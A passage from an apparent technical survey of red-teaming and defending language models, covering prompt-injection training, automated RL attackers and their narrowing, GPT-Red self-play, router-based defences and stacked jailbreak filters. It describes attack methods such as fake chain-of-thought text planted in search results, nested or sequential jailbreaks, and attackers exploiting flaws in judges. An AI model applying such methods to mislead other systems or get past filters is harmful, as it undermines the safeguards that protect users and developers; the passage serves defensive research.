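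3. Generate safe responses by warning the model not to expose private data, and keep only those in which it ignores the injection and completes the user's task.

The third step, filtering for completed tasks, discourages the injection version of over-refusal. A model that declined to summarise any suspicious email would leak nothing, but an attacker could exploit its refusals to block ordinary work. A model trained on responses to such a warning may still become reluctant to share private data when the user really wants it to, a problem Shi and colleagues raise for the warning itself. The trained model did as well as other leading models in a public ranking based on people's preferences, but a test of legitimate data-sharing requests would measure the risk more directly.

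Before running new attacks, Google DeepMind tested 1,799 injections that had been optimised against Gemini 2.0 and involved five tools absent from the adversarial training data. They succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which suggests that the training carried over well to unfamiliar tools. But a new search with TAP still succeeded nearly every time with the calendar tool, so testing only the old injections would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

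With the email tool, which the training did cover, the results of the new searches split the same way as in R2D2. Beam Search's success rate fell from 74.8% to 4.2%, while Actor-Critic's fell from 66.2% to 40.8% and TAP's from 99.8% to 53.6%. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability may have made the attacks in ordinary language harder to stop, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow malicious ones better. TAP found its best injection for the calendar in 2,160 queries, half as many as against Gemini 2.0, so training had not made its search longer either.

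## Language models trained against automated attackers

Gemini 2.5 resisted most of the old injections but still failed against a new search with TAP. A developer can respond by training an attacker together with the model, so that the attacker produces new attacks as the model improves. The attacker can generate an almost unlimited number of prompts, but they may all be alike. Training on 10,000 prompts that use the same trick is in effect training against one attacker.

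### Why the reward favours a few tricks

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score, called a reward, for each thing it tries and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. One round works as follows:

1. The attacker, a language model, writes a prompt.
2. The model under attack, called the victim or the defender, answers it.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores how harmful the answer is.
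4. The score becomes the attacker's reward, and an update makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that scored well.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used the simplest possible reward, 1 for a successful prompt and 0 for a failure. The attacker wrote 16 prompts for each harmful request, and the update weighted each prompt by its advantage:

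$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here rᵢ is the prompt's reward, and r̄ and σᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four prompts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The formula doesn't reward the attacker for varying its prompts. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, even when the prompts are nearly identical.

A small difference in success rates is enough to shift the attacker toward one kind of prompt. Suppose half the prompts present the request as fiction and succeed 60% of the time, while the other half ask for a translation and succeed 50% of the time. The average advantage is about +0.1 for fiction and −0.1 for translation. With each update, the attacker writes more fiction prompts and fewer translation prompts, even though the translation prompts work half the time.

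Most systems also penalise the attacker for drifting too far from an ordinary language model. With a penalty of weight β, the ideal attacker writes prompt x with a probability of

$$p(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where p_ref is the ordinary model's probability of writing the prompt and r is the expected reward. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, use a β of 0.1. Of two equally natural prompts with success rates of 60% and 50%, the ideal attacker would then write the better one 2.7 times as often. Tava's β was 0.005, for which the same formula gives a ratio of nearly 500 million. Tava's update rescales the rewards, so the formula is only a rough guide, but with such a weak penalty even a perfectly trained attacker would use almost nothing except its best trick.

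A stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker that has found high-reward prompts may stop searching for others. Yun and colleagues give examples from three attackers trained against a small Qwen model. One kept producing nearly identical requests for ways to get into a secure network. Another, which earned an extra reward for novelty, kept producing requests for network vulnerabilities, and the third for ways to find someone's home address.

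### An attacker narrowing during training

Tava trained an attacker and a defender together three times and measured how much variety the attacker kept. It measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) of attacks on the same request. After 24 attacker updates, the three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of the variety they had before training. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Attacks that framed the request as fiction or a thought experiment grew from 14% of the early successes to 63% of the late ones.

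The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause by comparing the same joint training with a version whose defender never changed and a version whose attacker learned half as fast. The table gives attack success rates against the original defender.

| Measure | Joint training | Fixed defender | Joint training, slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
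| Variety kept after 12 updates | 89% | 50% | 100% |
| Variety kept after 24 updates | 55% | 52% | 71% |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Share of attacks with the most common opening, last four updates | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

The attacker's range of attacks narrowed sooner against a fixed defender, but joint training ended with almost the same result, so changes in the defender can't be the main cause. Tava's evidence points to the reward. From the first update, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general, and an attack that resembled an earlier success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled an earlier failure.

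The attacker also abandoned methods that still worked. Late in the joint training, attacks with the most common four-word opening succeeded 62% of the time, and attacks with other openings 52% of the time. A standard measure of the effective number of openings is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. When one opening accounts for 85% of attacks, this number is at most 1.4, however many others the attacker uses occasionally. A defender trained on these attacks would get few examples of the other openings.

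The comparison uses one run of each version. Two versions had identical settings until the second update, but their variety scores already differed by 16 percentage points by then. Each defender update lasted only about 12 training steps, and a defender that learned faster might force the attacker to change more often.

### Measuring and rewarding variety

How narrow an attacker looks depends on the measure. In Tava's experiments, the attacks became more similar in meaning, but shared word sequences stayed about as rare as before. Longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, and the attacks grew longer during training. Matching for length raises the estimate of how much variety the three runs in the earlier study kept, from 61% to 63% up to 68% to 72%. In one of those runs, the mix of broad strategies became more even while the attacks within each strategy became more alike.

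Yun and colleagues found the opposite problem. Attacks that looked varied by embedding distance nearly all belonged to one category of harm, so the researchers also compare the categories that the judge assigns. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) instead group the successful prompts by similarity and count each group as one "unique attack". An attacker they trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, succeeded with 92% of its 1,024 prompts, but the successful prompts contained only three unique attacks. The number of groups depends on the similarity threshold, so it is useful for comparing attackers under the same threshold but isn't a true count of tricks.

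One remedy is to reward variety directly, which Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tried with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. In some runs the extra reward improved both variety and success on unfamiliar goals, but it made training less stable, and other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

Their main method gets variety from the instructions instead. Each instruction names a goal, such as producing malware, and adds a specific example and a way to disguise the request. Training raised the average success rate from 34% to 85% on goals from the training set and from 21% to 29% on new ones. But the successful attacks by the best of the trained attackers were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. When the team had trained an attacker for a single goal, with a fixed program as judge, the attacks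 were usually simpler and more often exploited flaws in the judge.

### Active Attacks

Yun and colleagues make old tricks stop paying. Their method builds on GFlowNets, a way of training a model to produce outputs in proportion to their rewards instead of only the best ones. In principle such an attacker should write many kinds of successful prompt, but the one that kept asking for home addresses was a GFlowNet. Active Attacks adds the following steps:

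1. Train the attacker for 1,000 steps, and save the prompts that get harmful answers.
2. Train the victim to refuse all the prompts saved so far.
3. Return the attacker to its starting state and clear its store of past prompts.
4. Repeat until the attacker has had five rounds.
5. Train a last attacker to imitate the prompts from every round, and train the final victim on 1,024 of its prompts.

Step 2 removes the reward for tricks the victim has learned to refuse, and step 3 stops the attacker from continuing to use them. Step 5 guards against forgetting, since a victim trained on successive rounds might lose its resistance to the first round's attacks. The extra training added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a run of more than 22 hours.

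The prompts covered six of the judge's eleven categories of harm when the victim was the small Qwen model. To test how useful the prompts were for defence, the team trained victims on each attacker's prompts and then tested every victim against every attacker. The table shows defence rates, the share of prompts that did not get a harmful answer, averaged over four victims. The first two attackers are simple. One is a language model that sees five examples of harmful prompts before writing its own, and the other has been fine-tuned on existing collections of such prompts. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement-learning method.

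| Victim's training prompts | Five examples | Fine-tuned | REINFORCE | PPO with novelty | GFlowNet | Active Attacks | Mean of all six | Mean of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.5% | 7.9% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 11.3% | 39.6% | 10.3% |
| REINFORCE | 99.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 83.0% | 62.9% | 45.0% | 81.5% | 72.7% |
| PPO with novelty | 99.2% | 99.2% | 86.6% | 100.0% | 60.8% | 51.5% | 82.9% | 74.7% |
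| GFlowNet | 99.7% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 83.6% | 97.9% | 71.9% | 91.0% | 86.7% |
| Active Attacks | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Even untrained victims resisted about 98% of the prompts from the two simple attackers. These results therefore reveal almost nothing about the effect of training, yet they make up a third of every average. Including them raises the average for untrained victims from 10.3% to 39.6%, and for REINFORCE-trained victims from 72.7% to 81.5%. Each trained victim's average also includes the attacker whose prompts it trained on. Against the three strong attackers they had not trained on, the REINFORCE-trained victims resisted only 63.6% of prompts.

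The victims trained on GFlowNet prompts look safe at 91.0%, but 28.1% of the prompts from Active Attacks still succeeded against them. The mean risk in the last row, 0.29%, is low enough to be informative. By the bound in the second section, no attacker's risk, averaged over the victims, can exceed 1.7%. The highest such average was 0.7%. The highest risk for a single victim was 2.9%, for the Qwen model against PPO with novelty.

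Some averages also hide large differences between runs. The Gemma victims trained on GFlowNet prompts resisted 66.7% of the prompts from PPO with novelty, with a standard deviation of 47.1 percentage points over three runs. Those figures are possible only if the victims resisted every prompt in two runs and none in the third. When an attacker has converged on one trick, its success rate mostly reflects whether the victim can resist that trick.

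Yun and colleagues emphasise that Active Attacks succeeds more than 400 times as often against the GFlowNet-trained Qwen model (31.28%) as GFlowNet does against the model trained on Active Attacks (0.07%). Across all four victim models, the rates are 28.1% and 0.24%, a ratio of about 117. The protection is clearly one-sided, but the ratio is unstable because its denominator is so small.

The prompts also transferred well to other models. Those collected against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, average defence rates of 97.5% to 99.4%.

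The attackers in these tests had finished training before the final victim existed. Yun and colleagues describe no test in which an attacker trains again on the final victim, so the 99.7% measures resistance to the kinds of prompt already collected. That resistance may not extend to new kinds, because their method depends on a reset attacker finding new weaknesses in a victim that has just learned to refuse the old ones. The variety of prompts levelled off after five rounds, but that doesn't show that a sixth attacker would have failed.

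The threat model is narrow too. The attackers' prompts were between 5 and 20 tokens long, too short for most of the elaborate disguises in the previous section. Some were barely harmful, such as a question about the treatment of choice for tetanus, which the judge classed as specialised advice. A victim that learns to refuse such questions may also refuse ordinary medical ones. The trained Qwen model did about as well as the original on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but these didn't measure over-refusal.

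### Stable-GFlowNet and pairwise tests

Kwon and colleagues trace part of the narrowing to the way GFlowNets train. To write prompts in proportion to their rewards, the attacker needs an estimate of the total reward over all possible prompts, and a poor estimate makes training unstable. Their method compares two prompts at a time, so the total cancels out:

$$L(y_1,y_2)=\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}-\log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right]^2$$

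Here π(y) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt y, and R(y) is the reward. If two prompts have rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is zero only when the attacker writes the first prompt three times as often as the second.

Two filters deal with an unreliable judge. One ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the difference may be due to chance. The other gives no reward to prompts that contain very improbable words, because judges sometimes give gibberish a toxicity score of 0.2 or 0.3. Without a restriction like this, the attackers learned to write gibberish and found no successful attacks.

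For every pair of attackers, Kwon and colleagues then trained a Qwen victim on prompts from one and tested it with prompts from the other. Among the other attackers, Jailbreak-R1 is a larger model that its developers trained against several victims, and Rainbow Teaming searches a fixed grid of topics and styles. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better for the victim. The last row averages all nine attackers in the study, including four that the table leaves out.

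| Attacker | Unique attacks on original victim | Original victim | Trained on GFlowNet | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 | 91.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 18 | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
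| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |
| Mean of nine attackers | – | 43.5% | 3.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

PPO was among the most successful attackers against the original victim but almost useless against every trained one. Including it in the test therefore makes each defence look better, and the developer learns little from it. The victim trained on Rainbow Teaming prompts had a mean risk of 17.2%, but Stable-GFlowNet's prompts succeeded against it 83.2% of the time.

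The one-sided pattern in Active Attacks appears here too. Stable-GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 22.5% of the time against the victim trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.03% of the time against the victim trained on Stable-GFlowNet prompts. The number of unique attacks alone doesn't explain which prompts are best for training. Jailbreak-R1 had four times as many unique attacks as GFlowNet, but training on its prompts gave worse protection against both GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet.

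This protocol measures how well existing attacks transfer to a new defence. The PPO attacker's near-zero success rates show that the victims had learned to refuse its three tricks. A new PPO attacker trained from scratch against one of those victims might well find three others.

### Self-play and GPT-Red

In self-play, the attacker and the defender both keep training, so the attacker always faces a recent version of the defender. Small experiments have given conflicting results on whether this keeps the attacks varied. Tava notes that Liu, Jiang and colleagues reported diverse attacks from online self-play in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), whereas a 2026 study of the AdvGRPO method reported a loss of variety, as did Tava's own experiments.

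OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red*. The attacker started from GPT-5.5 and trained with roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Each round of training had the following steps:

1. Choose an ordinary task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one of several defenders.
2. Choose a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as an email or a search result, and give the attacker a goal, such as stealing a password.
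3. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender, study the responses and submit a final version.
4. Reject the attack, with no reward, if it breaks the rules of the threat model.
5. Let the defender continue its task with the attack in place. Reward the attacker if it achieves its goal, and the defender if it resists and completes the task.
6. Update both models.

Because the defender must also complete the task, it gains nothing by refusing everything. The rules in step 4 matter because the attacker will exploit any gap in the scoring. In one of OpenAI's examples, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program counted as a violation.

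With only one defender, the attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against it but worse against others, and were also more likely to collapse. This agrees with Tava's finding that a fixed defender speeds up narrowing and that one changing defender doesn't prevent it. To address this, OpenAI trained the attackers against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick would work on all of them.

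To check the effect, OpenAI trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weakness. But an attacker that knew only one kind of attack for each defender would produce the same pattern. The test is therefore good evidence that the attacks vary from one defender to another, but weaker evidence that they vary against any single defender.

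Self-play can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each side forgetting how to counter old strategies. OpenAI found little sign of this in the attacker, since later versions were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. In a controlled comparison, defenders trained through self-play became more robust to held-out direct prompt injections than defenders trained against an attacker that did not learn.

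With GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-Red found working attacks in more scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition than the human competitors had. OpenAI says people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

### GPT-5.6 by type of attack

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, and many of the tests also came from GPT-Red. The results vary widely by type of attack. A fake chain-of-thought attack is text that imitates the model's private reasoning. For example, text planted in a search result may cite an invented policy and conclude that the model should upload a file, which the model then treats as a decision it has already made.

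| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake chain-of-thought | An attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Held-out attacks and tasks | Strong attacks, data sets and a whole domain kept out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
| Competition scenarios, new search | GPT-Red, with access to the defender | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded |
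| Competition scenarios, old prompts | Human competitors in 2025 | Resisted all, after correction of one grading error |

The gain on fake chain-of-thought attacks is very large, but it doesn't show how much GPT-Red contributed, because the two models are several releases apart and differ in other ways. GPT-Red also used this method in training. The held-out sets are a harder test. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. It also held out one data set from each broad area and all agentic coding data. On the worst of these sets, nearly half the attacks may still have succeeded, although errors in the labels and scoring sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

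The new search in the competition scenarios comes closest to an adaptive attack, since GPT-Red could test draft attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so a success rate below 4% doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against an attacker trained against it.

Five of the six tests for direct prompt injection, where the attack is in the conversation itself, use attacks from OpenAI's automated attackers. The sixth, TensorTrust, comes from an online game in which people attack and defend passwords. TensorTrust and the human competition prompts are valuable because they don't share GPT-Red's patterns of attack, but both sets of prompts are old.

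GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Any weakness it has in these areas could leave gaps in GPT-5.6's training data and make its tests too easy. For these types of attack, a developer would need separate test results from human attackers or from an automated attacker with different training.

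## Separate defences for separate attackers

The defences described so far mostly train one model to resist every attacker. A developer could instead train a specialist model against each attacker and add a router, which identifies the type of attack and sends the input to the matching specialist. This avoids the losses that come with joint training, and adding a new specialist doesn't make the others forget. But an attacker can also try to fool the router.

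### Routing images to specialists

In Tramèr and Boneh's black-border example, a very simple router sends CIFAR-10 photographs with black edges to a rotation specialist and the rest to a noise specialist. Their rotation specialist was about 82.6% accurate against rotations and shifts, and their noise specialist was 71.0% accurate against noise. A router that made no mistakes would therefore average 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for the better of their two jointly trained models.

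The best joint model's union accuracy of 65.7% might be no better than that of the two specialists, depending on how much the specialists' failures overlap. The noise specialist fails on 29.0% of photographs and the rotation specialist on 17.4%. If they never fail on the same photograph, their union accuracy is 53.6%. If the rotation specialist fails only where the noise specialist also fails, it is 71.0%.

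Combined attacks are a more serious problem for this router. If an attacker rotates a photograph slightly and then adds noise, the router sends it to the rotation specialist, which had zero accuracy against full-strength noise. The joint model was 56.0% accurate when the attacker divided one budget between rotation and noise. The router would probably do much worse, because even a small rotation puts black pixels at the edges and leaves most of the budget for noise.

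Averaging the specialists' answers instead of using a router doesn't solve the problem, since the ensemble may resist neither attacker. Suppose an attacker adds noise to a photograph of a cat. The noise specialist still gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, but the rotation specialist gives "dog" 95%. The average for "dog" is 67.5%, so the ensemble is wrong. A rotation can cause the same failure with the roles reversed. The fooled specialist is often very confident, and averaging gives its answer as much weight as the correct one.

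Routing also can't remove a conflict inherent in the task. Tramèr and Boneh's proof for their toy task covers every classifier, including a router combined with its specialists. Routing can help only when the attacks change inputs in distinguishable ways.

### PROTECTOR

In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) replaced the black-border rule with a trained router. Their system, PROTECTOR, first classifies the type of change made to an image, then uses a classifier adversarially trained against that type. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it did more than 5% better against the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks than earlier defences based on adversarial training. It also made large gains against a wider set of attacks that included spatial and colour changes.

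They argue that an attacker faces a trade-off, and prove it for a simplified setting. Noise typical of its type goes to the specialist trained to resist it. To reach a weaker specialist, the attacker has to make the noise look like another type, which may make it less able to change the answer. The invented figures below show when disguising the noise helps the attacker.

| ℓ∞ noise | Images sent to the wrong specialist | Success on those images | Success on the other images | Overall success |
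|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 95% | 50% | 52% |
| Disguised, but weaker | 60% | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| Disguised at no cost in strength | 60% | 95% | 50% | 77% |

The defence therefore depends on how much disguising an attack weakens it, and a proof for a simple task can't settle that for large networks. Nobody seems to have published an attack designed against PROTECTOR. The absence of one is weak evidence of safety, because, as *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* points out, attacks tailored to a defence have often shown that alternatives to adversarial training are much less robust than claimed. PROTECTOR's specialists do use adversarial training, so the router most needs further testing.

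Ordinary gradient attacks may be a poor test of a defence that routes inputs to specialists. When the router switches abruptly from one specialist to another, the gradient doesn't show how to cause the switch, much as in gradient masking. A better test attacks each specialist separately, looking for input changes that fool it and make the router choose it.

### Specialised parts within one network

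Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, put the router inside the network. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts the usual mean from each internal signal and divides by its usual spread. Liu and colleagues found that these statistics differ considerably between clean images and images with ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ noise. They therefore gave each normalisation layer four branches, one for each kind of image, while the rest of the network stayed shared. A small gate estimates the probability gₖ that the input belongs to kind k, and the layer's output is

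$$\hat{x}=\sum_k g_k\,\hat{x}^{(k)}$$

where x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ is the signal as normalised by branch k. If the ℓ∞ branch gives 1.0, the ℓ1 branch gives 2.0 and the gate puts 80% on ℓ∞ and 20% on ℓ1, the output is 1.2. A small error by the gate therefore changes the result only slightly.

Liu and colleagues report improvements of 10 to 20% over earlier defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their ℓ∞ tests included AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, but their ℓ1 tests relied on PGD and one other method. Since the usual ℓ1 version of PGD can miss many failures, the ℓ1 results may overstate the defence's robustness.

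*Mutual Adversarial Training* (2021) uses specialists only as teachers. It trains three specialists and one generalist for three types of noise. Each specialist trains on its own attack, and an extra term in the loss pushes its predictions on attacked images towards the other networks' predictions on the originals. This is meant to transfer the specialists' robustness to a single model, which needs no router but again has to resist every attacker.

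### A mixture of generators

Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Adversarial defenses via a mixture of generators*, compared separate and joint training directly, using handwritten digits. Their specialists are generators, networks that try to repair an attacked image before an ordinary classifier sees it. The system works as follows:

1. Every generator produces its own repaired version of the image.
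2. Another network, the discriminator, scores how much each version resembles an unaltered digit.
3. The version with the highest score goes to the classifier.
4. During joint training, only the generator with the highest score is updated, so the generators gradually specialise without being told which attack was used.

In separate training, each generator was trained on one known attack, and the generators were then combined with the discriminator from the joint system. The last row of the table gives the generators' mean accuracy when each faced only its own attack. The separately trained system would reach this accuracy if the discriminator always chose the matching generator.

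| Training | Three attacks | Five attacks | Nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 84.4% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| Separate | 94.9% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| Separate, with perfect routing | 96.6% | 81.3% | 78.2% |

Separate training was about ten points better each time. Part of that advantage comes from information about the attack type during training, which the joint system never had. The joint result also depended on how training began. Starting all the generators as slightly altered copies of one network raised the score for five attacks to 69.3%, although it lowered the other two scores.

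Routing errors explain less than two points of the failures with three attacks, but more than seven with five. Most of the drop between those two columns comes from one of the added attacks, uniform noise so strong that people could no longer recognise the digits. Even the generator trained specifically against it restored only 18.9% accuracy, so better routing could not have fixed the problem. The 73.9% average thus combines four attacks that the specialists handled well with one that they hardly stopped.

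Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk prepared their attacks against the classifier without the generators. An attacker who could search against the whole system might find images that mislead the discriminator or still fool the classifier after the repair, so these results cover only fixed attacks.

### Filters for language models

Specialised defences are easier to combine against jailbreaks because the right response to every jailbreak is a refusal. A developer can place several filters around the language model and block a prompt if any of them flags it. Only one filter has to detect an attack, and no router is needed to choose between them. However, false alarms accumulate because a harmless prompt has to pass every filter.

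Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested such combinations. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences and chose five attacks to represent the rest:

- Adaptive, a fixed template with a suffix found by an earlier search (despite its name, it did not adapt to the filters here)
- DSN, which adds suffixes found with another model's gradients
- Refusal, which tells the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal
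- SequentialBreak, which hides the request in a series of other prompts
- ReNeLLM, in which a language model rewords the request and nests it inside another task

Each attack had 5 to 80 attempts at each harmful goal and counted as successful if any attempt worked. The next table gives success rates against Vicuna, an older open model with 7 billion parameters, behind different input filters. The last column shows the average change in answer quality on ordinary instructions for three other models, as scored by a judge model.

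| Input filters | Adaptive | DSN | Refusal | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% | 94% | 100% | 91% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 1% | 94% | 100% | 94% | −8.9% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 60% | 0% | 57% | 94% | −0.8% |
| Perplexity filter and Prompt Guard | 0% | 1% | 0% | 57% | 86% | −9.1% |
| Prompt Guard and WildGuard | 0% | 3% | 0% | 9% | 43% | −9.6% |

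The perplexity filter blocks improbable text, such as the strings of odd tokens that DSN adds, but does nothing against the other four attacks. Prompt Guard, a small classifier, stops Adaptive and Refusal completely, so together the two defences stop three of the five attacks almost entirely. But the perplexity filter causes nearly all the loss in answer quality, and WildGuard, a larger classifier, stops DSN almost as well and also stops most SequentialBreak attacks, with about the same loss in quality.

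### CASCADE on newer models

Luo and Han recommend three combinations. The security version has two input filters (Prompt Guard and GPT-OSS-safeguard), a reminder to the model to behave responsibly, and three output filters. The usefulness version has the same input filters, no reminder and two output filters. The low-memory version has only Prompt Guard and WildGuard on the input. Luo and Han tested all three on two newer models with 200 harmful goals. "Refused" is the share of 250 harmless prompts that the system rejected.

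| Model and filters | Adaptive | DSN | Refusal | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM | Mean reduction | Answer quality | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, none | 74.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 52.0% | – | – | 0% |
| Security | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Usefulness | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Low memory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 21.5% | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
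| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, none | 96.0% | 28.5% | 66.5% | 99.5% | 92.0% | – | – | 0% |
| Security | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.5% | 0% | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| Usefulness | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| Low memory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.0% | 57.0% | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

The mean reduction is a poor guide to how well the remaining attacks work. On GPT-5.4-mini, the usefulness and low-memory versions differ by less than two points in mean reduction, but the most successful remaining attack works 1.0% of the time against one and 21.5% against the other. The mean weights each attack's percentage reduction equally, so lowering DSN from 2.0% to 0.5% counts as a worse result than lowering Adaptive from 74% to zero. On Gemini, the mean reduction is 84.8%, but ReNeLLM still works on more than half the goals.

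The low-memory version refused the fewest harmless prompts but reduced answer quality the most. A developer needs both tests, because the refusal test uses prompts that sound dangerous while the quality test uses ordinary instructions. Luo and Han attribute the higher refusal rates to extreme cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card details. But 8.0% is 20 of the 250 prompts, and neither model refused any of them without filters.

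A model's trained refusals add another layer of defence. SequentialBreak passed the security filters on 16.5% of goals with Gemini but on none with GPT-5.4-mini, whose training had already limited the attack to 7.5%. Against ReNeLLM, the filters provided most of the protection, since the attack succeeded on 52.0% of goals when GPT-5.4-mini had no filters. Training on collected attacks, as in the earlier sections, is therefore most valuable when it covers the attacks that the filters miss.

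### When failure rates multiply

Developers often hope that layers multiply. If each of two filters misses 10% of attacks, and the misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If they miss the same prompts, adding the second filter achieves nothing and the rate stays at 10%. The exact rule is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})$$

where the last term is the second filter's miss rate on prompts that have already passed the first. Using its ordinary miss rate instead is correct only if the failures are independent.

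The two filters' failures are unlikely to be independent when averaged over attackers. Suppose a developer faces ten equally common attackers, and the two filters fail independently against each one.

| Attacker | First filter misses | Second filter misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first nine | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| The tenth | 82% | 82% | 67% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 6.8% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 1%, but the true average is 6.8%, nearly all of it from the tenth attacker. If that attacker could defeat both filters every time, adding a third or fourth filter with the same weakness wouldn't help.

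In Luo and Han's results for Vicuna, ReNeLLM succeeded on 48% of goals against the two input filters of the usefulness version and 11% against its two output filters. If the two pairs failed independently, the rate against all four would be about 5%, and the measured rate was 4%. For SequentialBreak, the separate rates were 19% and 56%, which would give about 11%, but the combined rate was 20%. The output filters added no protection beyond the input filters, perhaps because a request buried among harmless ones makes both the prompt and the answer look mostly harmless. The dependence is probably stronger than this comparison suggests, since a single attempt has to pass all four filters, while the separate rates count a success on any of 36 attempts.

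Differences of a few percentage points mean little in these tests. Adaptive's success rate rose from zero to 3% when the output filters were added to the input filters, although a layer that only blocks answers should never help an attacker. Luo and Han don't explain the rise. The gap between 11% and 20% is larger, but it comes from only 100 goals.

Layers can also work better together than their separate results suggest. With the reminder alone, SequentialBreak still succeeded 96% of the time on Vicuna. Adding the reminder between the security version's two input filters and three output filters lowered the success rate from 19% to 5%. The benefit may depend on the model, because on Gemini the security version did slightly worse against SequentialBreak than the usefulness version, which has no reminder.

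All these rates come from attacks that Luo and Han chose for their success against unprotected models. An attacker who knows about the filters can search for prompts that pass all of them, so filters that failed independently on these attacks may fail together. A developer choosing a second layer should therefore test candidates on prompts that got past the first, including new ones written to do so, and compare how many each one stops.

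## Testing each attacker and reporting the result

Whether a developer trains a single model or surrounds it with filters, only separate tests can show which attackers still get through. The tests work best in this order:

1. Write down each attacker's threat model, including how many tries it gets on each input.
2. For each type of attack, run several methods on the same set of inputs.
3. Record the result of every try on every input.
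4. Fill in a cross-attack table, with defences as rows, attackers as columns and a success rate in each cell.
5. Add attackers that played no part in training, including at least one that searches against the finished defence.
6. Report the risk from the worst attacker and from the union beside the average, with the number of trials behind each figure.

### Fixing the conditions

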